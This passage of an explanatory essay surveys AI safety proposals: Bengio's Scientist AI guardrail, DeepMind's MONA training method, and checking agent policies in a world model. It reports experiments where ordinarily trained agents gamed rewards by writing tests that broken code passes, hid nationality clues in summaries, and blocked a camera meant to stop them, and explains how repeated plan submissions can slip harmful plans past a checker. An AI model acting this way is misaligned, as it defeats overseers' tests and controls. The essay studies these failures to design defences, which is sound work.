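Suppose one theory has a 95% probability and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while another has a 5% probability and gives it a 60% chance. The overall chance of harm is about 3.1%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would stop the action, even though the risk is below 1% under the more likely theory. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computation should make such a system safer, because its answers would get closer to the correct probabilities. An agent, by contrast, could use more computation to exploit a flawed reward.

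The paper describes a design that would be difficult to build. The system would need to understand the harms it estimates and keep considering theories that the data barely support. Its answers also affect the world when people act on them. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure, so training that rewards accurate forecasts could favour self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by having the system reason as if its answers had no effect.

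### MONA: limiting optimization over many steps

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", lets an agent act but changes how it learns. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in January 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step t with everything that follows:

r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …

MONA credits it only with

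r(t) + approval(t),

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The overseer can think ahead, but the agent gains nothing from a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that even incorrect code could easily pass. With MONA, the model got no credit for writing easy tests when its code later passed them, so it kept writing useful tests and produced better programs.

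Another experiment used loan applications and a reward that reflected a bias about nationality. The model first summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to plant hidden clues to the nationality in the summary, and MONA largely prevented this. In a simple grid world, an agent earned points for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera was meant to stop it after one box. The agent from ordinary training blocked the camera and delivered extra boxes, while the MONA agent delivered one.

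These are small tests, but each shows MONA preventing a trick that takes several steps. MONA can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, and it depends on an overseer who approves of the right things. It also limits what an agent can discover, since a human overseer might well have rejected a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. Byrnes thinks MONA is too restrictive to produce very capable AI, because the long, surprising plans it discourages are also what make agents powerful. For many jobs, though, a company may not want plans that nobody there can understand.

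### Checking a policy in a world model

A company can also use a world model to test an agent before letting it act. The agent's policy proposes actions, the model predicts their results, and a separate program or person checks those results for harm. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tried something similar in 2025, using its video model Veo to evaluate robot policies and look for unsafe behaviour. In more than 1,600 trials with real robots, the team found that Veo could predict which policies would do better.

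Ranking policies is easier than showing that one is safe. If a policy does serious harm in one session out of 10,000, 1,000 simulated sessions have only about a 10% chance of including a case, even if the simulator is perfect. The checker also has to recognize harm. A video may show a robot hitting someone, but a latent model's prediction is a list of unlabelled numbers. And if an agent makes several plans a second, a person can't inspect them all.

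An agent can also over-optimize the check. If the check misses 1% of harmful plans at random, a planner that submits 500 different harmful plans has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. The check is much safer if a rejection stops the agent and alerts a person than if the agent tries again.

### Adding a goal to a predictor

The most serious objection to separating prediction from goals is that anyone with a good predictor can add a goal to it. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the goal, and carry out the most promising one. This lookahead would turn Scientist AI into an agent. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk on the proposal, Bengio warns that people can delete the safety conditions from downloadable models or train the safety out of them. He adds that people who want humanity to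 disappear could use powerful models to create AI systems with goals opposed to ours.

Separation therefore protects people only while whoever controls the predictor wants to keep it separate. A company can restrict access and refuse to connect its model to a planner, but competitors may see an advantage in connecting theirs. Turning a predictor into a strong agent may take more than a short program. Most of the agents in Qian and colleagues' study did worse when given an exact simulator, and AlphaZero needed millions of practice games to learn which moves were worth searching. But a good predictor would make that training easier, because the agent could practise inside it.
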